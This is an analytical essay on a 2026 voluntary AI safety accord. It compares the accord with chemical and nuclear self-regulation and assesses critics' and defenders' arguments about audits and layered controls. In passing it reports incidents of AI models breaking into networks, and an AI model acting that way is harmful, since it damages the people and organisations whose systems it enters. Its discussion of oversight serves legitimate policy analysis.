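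The following month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which took place in France in February 2025. Outsiders could check this promise more easily. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, which required companies to set thresholds for intolerable risk. They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risk below those thresholds. The accord contains nothing as strong. Five of its signatories were among the 16, and Nvidia joined the Seoul commitments later.

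Many companies were late. That February, the Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, found that most of the 16, including Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the promise. By December 2025, ten of the 16 and Nvidia had published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The French company Mistral and China's Zhipu were among those that hadn't, and IBM had only summarised its existing practices. All six companies that later signed the accord eventually published a framework, so a promise to publish something by a set date seems to get results even without penalties.

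The frameworks' contents are less impressive. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, a gap that the accord's second step could help fill. Many frameworks used phrases like "may consider" for important decisions such as pausing development, which makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its word.

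These criteria are demanding for a young industry, and one of the researchers, Siméon Campos, had also helped develop the benchmark they were based on. But a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low marks weren't due only to unrealistic criteria.

Companies can also rewrite their frameworks after publishing them. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions from seven companies, including all of the accord's signatories except Nvidia. When a company made a material change to an existing commitment, it weakened, removed or relocated the commitment 75% of the time. That figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If they are counted as changes, the share falls to a little under half.

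The companies had promised in Seoul to explain such changes publicly. Zhu found that in their own accounts they did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes, or 30% if naming the general type of commitment counts. They were more likely to omit a change that weakened a commitment than one that strengthened it. For instance, Google DeepMind had a threshold for AI that substantially accelerates AI research, and gave a doubling of the pace as an example. It deleted the example while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions. The percentages exclude xAI, which gave no account of any of its four revisions.

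Zhu relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude models to classify the changes, and no second person classified them independently, so the exact figures are uncertain. The study also gives slight reason to doubt that legislation will solve the problem. California's SB 53 already requires developers to justify material changes, but a company can do that without listing what it removed, and the few revisions since the law took effect were no more open than earlier ones.

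### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

Nearly all the leading AI companies have made voluntary promises, so it's hard to tell from AI alone whether such promises change behaviour. The American chemical industry allows a better test, because some companies joined its voluntary programme and many others didn't.

A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. In 1989 the industry's American trade association launched Responsible Care and required all its members to join. They accepted ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices on subjects such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. But each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress every year. It sent the association the results, signed by its chief executive, and no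 outsider had to verify them. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". By the late 1990s the association had not expelled anyone for failing to meet the requirements.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether self-regulation works without penalties. They used the toxic emissions reports that American law requires factories to file with the government, covering 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, and gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals. They estimated each facility's expected emissions from its size and branch of the industry, then measured how far its actual emissions were above or below that estimate. This let them compare a large paint factory with other large paint factories.

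Companies that joined tended to be bigger and better known, and they polluted more than similar companies. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The study is fairly good evidence that Responsible Care didn't make its members cut pollution faster than other companies, but only weak evidence that it made them worse.

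Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, did fall by nearly half over the period. The rate of improvement rose after 1990, but mainly among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn the attention of campaigners and others to companies outside it. They add that members could have improved in ways that emissions don't measure, such as having fewer accidents.

They attribute the disappointing result to opportunism. If outsiders can't tell which members are making an effort, a bad company can join for the good reputation without spending money on improvement. Lenox adds in a later paper, *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (2004), that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, so each company has less reason to prevent a failure. AI companies are in a similar position. A company that tests carelessly keeps the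 savings, while a disaster at any one company could bring strict rules for all of them.

The chemical association eventually required its members to get independent certification. King and Lenox had hoped outside verification would help distinguish clean companies from dirty ones and make it possible to punish the dirty ones.

### Why the nuclear industry did better

American nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The institute's inspectors, some of them on loan from other companies, regularly visit every nuclear power station and grade it. Chief executives learn how their stations compare with others, and the industry's insurer has considered the grades when setting premiums.

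Joseph Rees concluded in a 1994 book about the institute that it had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. Such a reduction is harder to prove than a change in emissions, because serious accidents are rare and the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island.

King and Lenox think the nuclear industry had several advantages over the chemical industry. It had far fewer companies, and government regulation limited competition between them, so a company that spent more on safety was unlikely to lose customers to a cheaper rival. It also had what Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could punish companies that didn't cooperate with the institute. Twice the institute gave the commission its assessment of a station, and the commission then made its own inspection and, in one case, ordered a shutdown.

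The institute generally keeps its reports from the public. This suggests that AI auditors' findings could be useful without all being public, as long as someone with power over the company read them.

### How the accord compares

Some of the accord's promises are easy to measure, such as hiring an auditor by 31 December. The clause on hacking is better still because it promises a result, whereas Responsible Care's codes mostly covered how companies managed themselves. But the clause has no equivalent of the emissions reports that King and Lenox used. Anyone comparing the companies' records on break-ins would have to rely on disclosures that each made in its own way, and a company that searched its logs thoroughly could look worse than one that didn't. The promise of "robust" controls has the same vagueness that made the 2023 commitments hard to score.

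The accord's biggest improvement over its predecessors is outside verification. Neither the 2023 signatories nor the chemical companies of the 1990s had to hire an auditor. But each AI company will pick its own auditor, so it could choose a more lenient one. Nuclear companies can't do this because a single institute inspects them all. The six AI companies could use their promised meetings on standards to set up a shared inspectorate. With only six members, it would be easier to run than Responsible Care was with about 160, though the companies compete much more fiercely than nuclear utilities did.

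The accord has no penalties, and no association exists that could expel a signatory. King and Lenox note that antitrust law often limits the penalties an industry can impose on its own members, so pressure to comply would probably have to come from elsewhere. Insurers could charge more to cover a company with a bad audit, as the nuclear industry's insurer has done for stations with bad grades, but they would need to see the audit.

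Trump's veto weakens the threat of new laws, even with Democrats about to control Congress. But the Commerce Department's export controls, which took Anthropic's best models off the market in June, already give the government a power similar to the nuclear commission's. The department doesn't receive the auditors' reports, though, and nothing in the accord links a bad audit to export controls. If the Super Intelligence Force asked for the reports and passed the worst ones to the department, the accord would start to look like the nuclear arrangement. For now it is closer to Responsible Care with auditors added. Most of the six companies will probably name an auditor on time or soon afterwards, just as they eventually published the frameworks they promised in Seoul. There is much less reason to expect them to delay a profitable model because an auditor advised it.

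## Karl Bode's criticism and the case for self-policing

The journalist Karl Bode dismissed the accord the day after the signing, in *Trump's New 'AI Guardrails' Are Worthless Gibberish* (2026). He was mostly right that nobody can enforce it, and right that early news reports left out its lack of penalties. But he went too far in saying that it means nothing and that the courts would defeat any attempt to turn it into law. His account of the companies' motives is plausible, though the evidence can't settle it. Defenders of self-policing have a good answer to part of his criticism: companies can start voluntary checks well before a law could require them.

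### What Bode claimed

Bode has covered telecoms companies and their regulators for about two decades. He writes for the technology site Techdirt as well as for his own site, The Fine Print. His essay is openly hostile to Trump and to the executives who went to the lunch, and a good deal of it consists of insults. Apart from those, he makes five claims:

1. The accord is a set of generic recommendations that nobody can enforce.
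2. Companies like self-regulation because it persuades people that they don't need regulators, or laws on privacy, labour and the environment.
3. The companies signed because they were afraid of public anger about data centres.
4. The accord's suggestion that its steps might become law is empty, because the Supreme Court blocks regulators and Congress is too corrupt to act.
5. News organisations presented a performance as serious policy, because doing so suits their owners financially.

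Bode's claim about enforcement mostly holds, since a company that broke the accord would probably face no direct legal penalty. But he also wrote that the recommendations "mean absolutely nothing". His example, which advises companies to monitor their "automated hacking software" more carefully, is a parody, not a quotation from the accord. The real clause on hacking is more specific, and a break-in would plainly contradict it. Bode also cites the misspelling under Trump's signature as a sign of sloppiness. The error suggests haste but doesn't affect whether the four steps make sense.

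Bode wrote before the Super Intelligence Force set deadlines for the companies and before the Justice Department mentioned the accord in its guidance to prosecutors. Both actions show that officials can find uses for the accord even though they can't enforce it.

The French lawyer Eric Barbry took a more careful view in an AFP explainer published by New Vision, *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Like Bode, he asked who would punish a company that failed to comply. He thought the audit was the most powerful measure in the document but said it wouldn't stop incidents like the summer's break-ins. But he also said that voluntary codes "cannot simply be brushed aside", especially when calls for regulation are growing. A company that ignores its own code strengthens those calls.

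### Facebook, CNN and the advertising industry

Bode argues that companies use self-regulation to avoid real regulation, and he supports this by comparing the accord with three bodies. Their powers differ widely, and two of them have powers that the accord doesn't give to anyone.

Facebook, now Meta, set up its Oversight Board in 2020 to review the company's decisions about what people may post. The board can order Meta to restore or remove a post, and Meta has promised to comply unless doing so would break the law. Meta pays for the board through a separate trust, and the board publishes its decisions. In 2021 the board upheld the suspension of Trump's account but ruled that Facebook shouldn't have made it indefinite. Facebook then limited the suspension to two years.

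However, the board can only recommend changes to Meta's general policies, and it depends on Meta for information. Bode links to a CNN report about one of the worst examples of this, in October 2021, when the board said that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about "cross-check", a system that gave prominent users' posts extra review before the company removed them. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech, and the board later complained that Meta had announced these changes hastily.

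Bode's comparison to Meta's Oversight Board is fair in that Meta decided what the board could rule on, just as each AI company can decide what its auditor examines. But the board can make some binding decisions and tell the public about them, while an auditor under the accord can do neither, so the accord is weaker than the board in these respects.

The Oversight Board also did not prevent regulation everywhere. In 2022, two years after the board began work, the European Union adopted the Digital Services Act, which allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. Congress passed no similar law, but the First Amendment would have made that difficult even if the board had not existed.

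The proposed oversight board at CNN is a poor comparison. It was still only a plan when Bode wrote, with no record to judge. Techdirt had reported a week earlier that Paramount, the media company behind the plan, would pick the members itself, which resembles AI companies choosing their own auditors. But the First Amendment stops the government from supervising a news channel's journalism, so a CNN board couldn't take the place of a regulator. Congress could, however, regulate how AI companies test their models.

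The National Advertising Division is the most useful of the three. The American advertising industry created it in 1971, when consumer groups were pressing for stricter rules, so Bode has a point about its purpose. A nonprofit, BBB National Programs, now runs it. A company that thinks a rival's advert is misleading can file a complaint. The division asks the advertiser for evidence, decides whether it supports the advert, and publishes the result. It can't fine anyone or order a company to withdraw an advert, but most companies follow its decisions. It can refer those that refuse to the Federal Trade Commission, which can take them to court.

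The division's record with T-Mobile shows both its use and its limits. In 2025 AT&T ran adverts saying that the division had asked T-Mobile to correct its marketing 16 times in four years. If so, the earlier decisions hadn't taught T-Mobile to be much more careful. But they did give the public and T-Mobile's competitors a record of its behaviour, and nobody will have a record like that for AI companies unless they choose to publish their auditors' findings. (The division objected to the adverts because it bans companies from using its decisions in their marketing, and AT&T sued it.)

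Elon Musk said that the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework", according to New Vision. That describes the advertising system better than the accord, under which each company assesses itself and hires someone to check the assessment. Letting the six companies file complaints against each other might improve the accord. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have good reason to look for faults in each other's testing. They would also have reason to exaggerate, so someone independent would still need to judge the complaints.

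These examples support a narrower claim than Bode's, that companies often set up such bodies under pressure and keep control of the limits that matter most to them. They don't show that the bodies prevent regulation, and the commission still brings its own cases over false advertising. Research on the chemical industry's voluntary programme is better evidence that self-regulation without penalties achieves little.

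Bode also exaggerates the accord's scope when he says its goal is to show that companies need no oversight of their environmental, labour or privacy practices. The four steps cover controls on frontier models. Following all of them would give a company no new argument against a privacy law or a limit on data centre emissions.

### The defenders' arguments

David Sacks defended the accord most enthusiastically. He credited Trump with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety and, according to New Vision, called the lunch "the Bretton Woods of Super Intelligence". At Bretton Woods in 1944, 44 countries agreed on rules for the postwar economy, created the International Monetary Fund and took on obligations to it. The comparison doesn't help Sacks much, because the companies created no institution on 29 September and took on no obligations of that kind.

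His point about responsibility is better, and is a partial answer to Bode's view that self-regulation is a trick. The people who train a model understand it much better than an outside official can. A company that relies on a regulator's approval may aim to pass the inspection rather than find every fault, and it can blame the regulator if something goes wrong. It has less of an excuse if it has publicly accepted responsibility for its models.

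The crashes of two Boeing 737 Max airliners in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, partly support both sides. American regulators had approved the plane, so approval didn't guarantee safety. But they had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, partly because those employees knew the plane best. Expertise inside a company is valuable but doesn't remove the pressure to finish on time. Accepting responsibility normally means accepting some consequence for failure, and the six companies didn't agree to any.

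Sacks's earlier position makes Bode's suspicion of him more reasonable. According to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026), Sacks believes that any federal regulation would harm American innovation and make the country fall behind China. Fortune cites a Politico report that he told Trump in May that even voluntary government testing could become a licensing regime in practice. He was happier with the accord, which gives the government no part in the testing. But his warning in May conflicts with Bode's theory that companies use voluntary schemes to prevent regulation, because Sacks feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to it.

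Robles reported on the day of the signing that JD Vance prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. That preference leads to the best reply to the charge that the accord is worthless. If Bode is right that Congress won't act and the courts would stop regulators from acting alone, voluntary measures are about all the federal government can get, and they may be worth having even if they are weak.

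Voluntary commitments can also start sooner than legal requirements. The companies accepted commitments with set dates on 3 December, 65 days after they signed the accord. Illinois won't require audits until 2028, and most of the SAFE AI draft would take effect 18 months after Congress passed it. At the current pace of releases, an auditor who started work in January 2027 could examine several generations of models before the first required audit in Illinois.

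Bode could answer that the accord makes a law less likely, because politicians can now say they have dealt with the problem. This is a serious worry, but there is little sign of it so far. By early December, members of Congress had put forward three proposals stronger than the accord. The election result may partly explain this, since Democrats will have more power to pass bills from January.

Cooperation also worked partly because the government could threaten companies. The Force told them in October that repairing the harm their models caused was "not optional", and every company knew that the Commerce Department had taken Anthropic's best models off the market in June. Vance's approach might get much less from companies if they had nothing to fear from refusing.

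Mark Zuckerberg stressed the layers of checks, saying that the companies would have robust internal controls and that auditors would check the procedures and report to the boards, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. Several imperfect checks can work well together. If the controls, the internal team and the outside auditor each caught 70% of dangerous faults, and each missed faults independently of the others, about 3% of faults would get past all three (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027).

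But that calculation depends heavily on the three layers being independent. If the internal team and the auditor both rely on logs that the controls produce, nobody will catch a fault missing from the logs. In the worst case, all three miss the same 30%, and the extra layers add nothing. An auditor who runs separate tests is therefore much more useful than one who reviews the company's paperwork.

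Even preparing for an outside check can help. Anthropic's own search for break-ins missed one that its staff later found while gathering transcripts to share with METR. This is a good reason to think Zuckerberg's layers can be useful, and it counts against Bode's claim that the accord means nothing. Bode could still point out that Anthropic disclosed that break-in before it signed anything.

Shri Narayanan, who saw the accord as an attempt to balance regulation and innovation, told Rugaber and colleagues that innovation includes better safety and security as well as more capable models. A law that required one method of monitoring could discourage companies from replacing it with a better one, so Bode oversimplifies when he writes as if less regulation means less safety. But the accord adds no regulation, so companies keep all of their freedom and can use it to improve capabilities instead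 of safety.

Narayanan's colleague Robin Jia raised a doubt that applies to all these defences, saying it was crucial that the leading labs' intentions be "well-aligned with the broader interest of the American public". Sacks and Vance mostly take this for granted. Companies and the public often want the same thing, since a model that breaks into a customer's network is bad for business. Their interests are most likely to conflict when a delay would be expensive and the people at risk are strangers to the company, as when OpenAI's executives reportedly dismissed warnings about its tests.

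Jia also pointed to the recent hacking incidents and said that the consequences would grow as models improve. This weakens the argument that companies should adjust their controls as they learn from experience. Learning from mistakes is sensible when they are small, as most of the summer's were, but it would be a bad plan for the sort of attack Amodei thought might be possible within a year.

OpenAI's behaviour on the day of the signing provided evidence for both sides. Sam Altman told CNBC that the company was "pacing our progress", which sometimes meant not training a model. According to Basu, he also said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". No law required either form of restraint. But Basu adds that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who would presumably expect it to keep growing quickly.

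### Why the companies signed

When a reporter at the White House asked whether his support for data centres could hurt Republicans in November, Trump replied that the companies would make communities "happy" and promised "massive contributions" from them, according to The Straits Times. Some of the same companies had already used a voluntary pledge to calm anger about data centres, and like the accord, it wasn't legally binding. The Decoder's *Tech giants make non-binding White House pledge* reports that Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle promised at the White House to cover their data centres' electricity costs.

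Still, the accord would be an odd way to placate people who don't want a data centre nearby, because none of its four steps concerns data centres. Microsoft and Amazon face the same anger and signed the electricity pledge, but didn't sign the accord. The accord fits the summer's break-ins much better, because it has a clause about hacking.

Pressure for binding safety rules was also growing. On 21 September, more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, demanded compulsory tests and outside reviews for the most capable models, New Vision reports. The United States, Britain, France, China and Russia didn't join them. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 55% of respondents said it would be good to slow AI development. Fear of stricter rules therefore explains what the companies signed at least as well as fear of protests over data centres does. That explanation would still support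 Bode's broader view that companies volunteer to avoid being forced.

The signatories probably had different reasons for signing. Bode's explanation fits Jensen Huang fairly well, since he sells the chips that fill data centres. It fits Dario Amodei less well, because he had been asking for legislation and his company later circulated a draft bill. The bill was weak, but someone who only wanted to convince voters that laws were unnecessary wouldn't have written one. Bode also ignores Anthropic's long dispute with the administration when he claims that all the executives "enthusiastically support" Trump.

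Bode is right that the event was partly a performance. Trump led a row of chief executives onto the White House driveway and took questions for about half an hour while they stood behind him. But governments also hold elaborate ceremonies for treaties they intend to keep, so the staging is weak evidence about whether the companies were sincere. Private messages or sworn testimony about the decision to sign would be better evidence, but none seems to have become public.

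### Whether the steps could become law

Bode gives little weight to the accord's closing sentence about codifying the four steps. On the courts, he links to an article about *Loper Bright*, a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' reasonable interpretations of unclear statutes. The decision makes it harder for an agency to stretch an old law to cover AI, but it doesn't stop Congress from passing a new law that clearly requires audits or clearly gives an agency the power to set the details.

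He also writes that the Court has ensured regulators will lose "any time" they try to check corporate power, which isn't true. In 2025 the justices unanimously sided with the Food and Drug Administration over its refusal to let two companies sell flavoured vaping liquids. Companies need the agency's permission before they sell a new product of this kind, much as the MONITOR Act would require AI companies to get permission before they release a model.

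Bode is more convincing about Congress, which wasn't close to passing an AI safety law in September. Corruption is one possible explanation, but so are the Senate's procedures and the president's opposition to new rules. Money may well matter too. Greg Brockman and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times. But the industry doesn't always get what it wants; for example, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws.

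Bode's biggest omission is state legislation. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), issued on 3 September by the lead sponsors of what they described as the three strongest state laws on frontier AI, called the recent incidents a warning shot. Illinois had enacted something close to the accord's third step in July, two months before the six companies promised to do it voluntarily.

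### What the first reports told readers

Bode accuses the press of putting "lies completely unchallenged in headlines" and of failing to explain that the accord meant nothing. He reproduces three headlines and links to reports by Reuters, Politico and Axios. A fair test of early coverage is whether it told readers that the accord was voluntary and had no penalties, and that some people doubted it would work.

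The table covers the full reports by the Associated Press, Reuters and Axios, but only the headline and summary of the Fox Business report and of CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). A dash marks points that depend on the rest of those two articles. The table leaves out Politico.

| Report | Headline | "Voluntary" in the text | Lack of penalties | Critics |
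|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press, by Rugaber and colleagues | "Self-police" | Yes, in the first sentence | Not mentioned | Jia and Pascal |
| Reuters, in The Straits Times | "Voluntary" | Yes, in the first sentence | Not mentioned | None quoted, but cites a critical poll |
| CBS News | "Voluntary" and "morally binding" | Yes, in the summary | – | – |
| Axios, by Basu | "Constitution" | No, but describes "self-regulation" | Not mentioned | No outside critic; Amodei calls it "a start" |
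| Fox Business, by Compton | "Separate SI accord" | Not in the summary | – | – |

Most of these outlets made it clear that the companies had volunteered. Reuters seems to have made this clearer during the evening. The Jerusalem Post carried a version of its story whose first sentence had executives agreeing to "establish standards for AI". About two hours later, the version in The Straits Times had them agreeing to "voluntary standards". A careful reader would have understood that the standards were voluntary even from the earlier version, which described the document as urging and asking companies to act. Newspapers often write their own headlines for agency stories, so the word "voluntary" in The Straits Times headline may not have come from Reuters. Fox Business gave most of its headline and summary to the order that renamed AI.

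Bode's complaint is strongest on penalties. None of the three full reports told readers that a company could break the accord without penalty. Readers might infer this from the word "voluntary", but Trump's phrase "morally binding" could easily suggest that the companies had a real obligation. Other journalists soon did better. Mascellino wrote on 30 September that the accord created no new regulatory requirements, and the AFP explainer said the next day that it had no stated way to hold companies liable.

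The Associated Press also quoted two sceptics and reported that some people objected to the accord's vague, broad language. This was a politer version of Bode's main criticism, published the evening before his. Basu quoted no outside critic, but wrote in the same article that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside safety warnings. It's hard to read either report as an advertisement for the accord.

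"Lies" is also the wrong word for these headlines, because Trump did compare the document to a constitution and call it morally binding, and the headlines put his words in quotation marks. Bode doesn't think accurate quotation is enough. In *Musk's Fake Flying Car And 'CEO Said A Thing!' Journalism* (2026), he uses Tesla's demonstration of a supposedly flying car to attack reporters who repeat an executive's dubious claim and rely on quotation marks to signal doubt. He argues that headlines matter especially because 59% to 75% of people never read further.

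He misdescribes those percentages, which are about links on social media rather than the proportion of people who read only headlines. The lower one comes from research on Twitter in which 59% of the shared links got no clicks, and the higher one from research on Facebook in which people shared about 75% of links without opening them first. His general point is still sensible, since many people see a headline and move on. A reader who saw only "constitution" would have had a much more impressive idea of the accord than one who saw "voluntary".

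Headlines varied by outlet. *President Trump Just Secured a Major AI Safety Accord* (Bolt, 2026), published by the conservative site Townhall, fits Bode's description well. On the evening of the signing, Political Wire had already called the deal vague in its headline, *Trump Announces Vague ‘Morally Binding’ AI Deal* (2026).

Bode also faults reporters for leaving out what Trump had done to the agencies that protect the public, and he has a good case. None of the three full reports mentions that the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, had lost about a third of its staff in 2025. CISA helps organisations respond when someone breaks into their systems, so the cuts were relevant to an agreement about AI models that do so. Reporting them would have helped readers judge how much the country was relying on the companies' own controls.

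Bode's explanation, that the press ignores corruption because doing so benefits its owners, is much harder to support. Reuters, one of the outlets he names, reported the Brockmans' donation in its story about the accord. The Associated Press is a nonprofit cooperative. PBS, a public broadcaster with no owner who could profit, used a very similar headline in *Trump announces accord signed by top AI companies to 'self-police' development* (2026).

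CBS is a better test because David Ellison runs its owner, Paramount. His father, Larry Ellison, co-founded Oracle, which is spending heavily on data centres for AI. CBS still put "voluntary" in its headline. One evening's headlines can't rule out that owners influence which stories their journalists pursue over months. But haste explains the missing context at least as well. Trump published the text in the evening, and reporters had only a few hours to describe it, let alone identify what it left out.
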